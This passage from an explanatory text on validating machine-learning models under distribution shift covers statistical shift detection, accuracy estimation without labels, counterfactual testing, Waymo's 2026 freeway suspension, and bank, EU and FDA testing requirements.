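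Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of doing this for images. They treated it as a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. Comparing images pixel by pixel works poorly, so they first condensed each image into a few numbers. The best method overall used the classifier's own output. If a classifier chooses among ten kinds of object, it gives each image ten probabilities, and the tester compares the old and new values of each one using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

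Z = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Here F(z) is the share of values at or below z, and the maximum is over all z. Each of the ten comparisons could produce a false alarm, so the researchers divided the usual 5% significance level by ten.

The method was tested on handwritten digits and small photographs altered with noise, rotation and other changes. With 100 new images, it detected 82% of the large shifts and 14% of the small ones. With 10,000, it detected all the large shifts and 54% of the small ones. Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were also hard to detect.

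Some of the shifts the method detected did no harm. In one test, the researchers trained a classifier on objects photographed from one side and tested it on photographs from the other. The method correctly reported a shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The method even found a harmless shift between the standard training and test sets of a famous collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes lean slightly differently in the two sets.

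Statistical significance depends on sample size as well as on the size of the shift. For a single comparison at the 5% level, with n cases in each sample, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic Z has to exceed about 1.36 × √(2/n). This is 0.19 for 100 cases, 0.019 for 10,000 and 0.0019 for a million, so a busy service will detect differences far too small to matter. Frequent testing also adds false alarms. A weekly test at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one alarm in a year even if nothing changes.

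Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to find out whether a shift is harmful. They train a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones, pick the new cases it scores as most distinctive, and have a person label those. If the original model does badly on them, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, this needed only a small fraction of the labels a full test would have needed.

Comparing inputs can also miss a harmful concept shift, such as the one that occurred when lenders stopped checking borrowers' jobs.

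### Estimating accuracy before outcomes are known

Two papers from October 2026 try to estimate a model's current accuracy without waiting for outcomes. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer. If a model's probabilities were reliable, its average confidence would equal its accuracy. But neural networks are usually overconfident, so the probabilities first need correcting on labelled cases from the original source.

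One of the corrections they build on uses a confidence threshold. Suppose the pneumonia model is right on 90% of a held-out set of X-rays, and its confidence is above 0.8 on 90% of that set. If its confidence is above 0.8 on only 78% of the X-rays at a new hospital, its estimated accuracy there is 78%.

A single threshold can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the others, because models tend to be overconfident about common answers and underconfident about rare ones. A tool called MOVAL therefore fits a separate correction for each answer. Its best version averages three methods of doing this.

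Across three image-classification tasks, MOVAL's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. In one task, a skin-lesion model was trained on one collection of images and tested on seven collections from other institutions. Estimates based on the model's uncorrected confidence were off by an average of 20.8 points there, and MOVAL reduced this to 3.9.

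The estimates were much worse for measures doctors often care about more. Across the same three tasks, the average error was 15.8 points for sensitivity (the share of disease cases a model catches) and 24.1 points for precision (the share of its positive results that are right). A hospital that needs to know whether a model catches 90% of cancers or 75% can't rely on an estimate that is off by an average of about 16 points.

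MOVAL works best when only the scanner or the way images are taken has changed. It assumes that a given level of confidence means the same thing at the new hospital as at the old one. This assumption fails for the digit classifier that used only colour. After the colours were swapped, the classifier could have been fully confident and wrong every time, and its estimated accuracy would have been 100%. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues accept that no method of this kind is guaranteed to work under every shift. They recommend a manual review if the estimate falls below the pass mark, if different measures of confidence disagree, or if the estimated mix of diagnoses differs greatly from the original one.

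### Reproducing an observed shift on old cases

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that the same change in the data can have two different causes. Its example is a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. If recorded listening falls, customers may be losing interest, or a fault in the company's software may have replaced some of their listening counts with zeros. In the second case, the customers are no more likely to leave than before, but the model will predict that they are.

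Existing methods usually assume one cause. Reweighting the old customers to match the current ones makes sense if the customers have changed. Another method, optimal transport, matches current records to old ones and assumes that the outcomes stayed the same, which makes sense if only the recording has changed. The table shows how far each method's estimate of the model's F1 score was from the truth, in points out of 100. (F1 combines the share of departing customers the model identifies with the share of its alerts that are right.)

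| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers listened less | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| Software fault | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

When both causes were present, either method did worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

Leest and colleagues recreate both changes on old cases with known outcomes. The company's software logs which steps failed and how often, so the researchers damage the old records in the same way and at the same rate. They then reweight the old customers to match the current ones, using only columns that the fault didn't affect, and score the model on the altered records. They can also repeat the test with one fault removed to estimate how much fixing it would help.

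They tested this on data with real differences between groups or periods, and added simulated faults. When the customer data had missing values, the new method's estimates of accuracy were off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for reweighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. The new method was usually the best, but not always. For F1 on a set of loans with missing values, assuming no change was slightly better.

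In a 12-week demonstration with five faults, the most visible fault was not always the one most worth repairing. In week 6, many records had lost their customer profiles, but restoring them would have helped only a little, less than correcting a mistake in how the system recorded payment methods. In week 12, updating outdated listening data would have lowered the F1 score.

The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers leaving almost doubled. The researchers don't know what caused the fall, but it wasn't the faults they had added. The company would have discovered the fall only when the outcomes arrived 37 days later.

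Their method requires the relation between the columns used for reweighting and everything else to stay the same, and the old data to include every kind of current customer. In most of the experiments, the researchers also knew exactly which faults were present. The errors grew when they left some of four simultaneous faults unidentified, and a company with poor logs would have the same problem. None of these tests took place in a working business.

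### Flagging single unfamiliar cases

The methods so far judge a whole batch of cases. If only a few cases are strange, it may be better to flag them individually and hand them to a person. Rabanser and colleagues mention a simple detector from 2017 that flags any case in which the model's highest probability is below some threshold. Other methods flag cases on which several trained models disagree, or measure how far a case lies from the nearest training cases.

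A model can be most confident about the inputs that least resemble its training data. Suppose a simple model computes one number x from an X-ray and gives the probability of pneumonia as 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If x was always between −3 and 3 in training, the highest probability the model gave there was about 95%. If a faulty scanner then produces an x of 20, the model will give a probability of more than 99.999%, and a detector that flags only low-confidence predictions will let the X-ray through.

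Comparing several models doesn't help if they have all learned the same shortcut, as all five of Hu and colleagues' digit networks did. Measuring how far an input is from the training data can fail too, because an X-ray may look ordinary in every respect except the small one that matters for the diagnosis.

Even a fairly good detector makes extra work and misses some cases. Suppose 200 of 10,000 X-rays come from an unfamiliar scanner, and the detector flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Radiologists have to read 650 flagged X-rays, of which 160 are from the unfamiliar scanner, and the detector misses the other 40 from that scanner. Developers should also test the detector on realistic cases, such as X-rays from a scanner they left out of training, because these are much harder to catch than a photograph of a cat.

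### Retesting after changes, and Waymo's freeway pause

A test result applies to one version of a model used in one way. Retraining, a software update, a new scanner or a new group of patients can all make the result out of date. This can also happen when developers leave the model alone while the world changes, as OFHEO did with its mortgage model. Developers need to keep retesting for as long as people use the model.

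Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had to return to an earlier stage of its release in November 2026 after its cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, with no collisions or injuries. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, but its cars could still use city streets, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026).

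Waymo had already tried to fix a similar problem. On June 16 it began installing a software fix for cars that could enter freeway construction zones, according to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). In a July filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the cars that entered these zones earlier in the year may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. Neither explanation implies that such zones were missing from the training data, and the filing predates the autumn incidents.

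A second fix may also have failed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal investigators are examining whether a 2025 update kept the cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update.

In November Waymo had no finished remedy for the closed lanes, so it kept its cars off freeways altogether. Banning them only from closed lanes would have been less disruptive, but a car can't follow that rule if it doesn't recognise the closure, whereas it can reliably tell from a map whether a road is a freeway. Earlier in 2026, after problems with flooded roads, Waymo similarly tightened the limits on the weather its cars could drive in and updated their maps, according to NHTSA.

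Staying off freeways prevents further incidents there but provides no evidence that a later fix works. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that Waymo planned to continue freeway tests with trained specialists. If the three incidents on November 9 count as one event, there were nine events in 40 days. By the rule of three, about two weeks without an incident, at the same amount of freeway driving, would show that the rate had fallen. Showing a 90% drop would take more than four months, and longer with a smaller test fleet. The number of closures the cars pass would be a better measure than the number of days.

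### Who should validate

Developers usually know a model best, but they also have the most to gain from approving it. Before 2008, even bankers who distrusted the Gaussian copula had reasons to keep using it. The Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, addressed this problem in their 2011 guidance on model risk. They told banks to subject models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Reviewers need the right incentives, enough expertise and enough influence. An expert whose bonus depends on the model has the wrong incentives, and a junior analyst whom the traders can ignore has too little influence.

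In the 2011 guidance, regulators also told banks to test models in a variety of market conditions, including ones they wouldn't ordinarily expect. In April 2026 the regulators replaced it with revised guidance, which keeps the principle of effective challenge but gives banks more freedom to match the work to each model's risk. The revised guidance doesn't cover generative AI. Because it isn't binding, banks still decide which shifted conditions to test and how severe to make them.

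Independent reviewers also need independent data. If they rerun the developer's tests on the developer's cases, they may catch a coding error or a leak, but their evidence will have the same gaps as the developer's. The University of Michigan's test of Epic's sepsis model was more informative because independent reviewers tested the model on different patients.

### What European and medical-device law requires

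The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring, to be accurate and robust enough for their purpose throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including ones that arise in their surroundings. Developers must test them against measures and thresholds set in advance, using data that reflect the places and circumstances of intended use. A company selling to rural hospitals would therefore have trouble defending a test that used only city patients. But the Act doesn't list the shifts to test or set a minimum accuracy, so developers make most of those choices themselves. For many high-risk uses, they can also assess their own compliance without an outside examiner.

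A 2026 amendment postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review reports both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Medical-device law bases testing on the manufacturer's stated intended use. In the United States, the manufacturer validates the software, and the FDA reviews the evidence for most diagnostic software before it goes on sale. In its 2025 draft guidance, the FDA recommended test data that are independent of the training data and representative of the intended patients, with separate results for important groups. Such data can test a model under shifted conditions if the training data came from somewhere else, but the FDA's general rules don't specify which shifts to test. In the EU, an independent organisation called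 a notified body must assess most diagnostic software, but the manufacturer still designs the tests.

The FDA can also approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes to a model. The plan describes what the manufacturer may change, how it will retest the model and what result the model must achieve. Once the FDA approves it, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan covers only changes to the device. When a hospital replaces its scanners, the model's inputs change even though the model doesn't, so the hospital has to arrange the retest.
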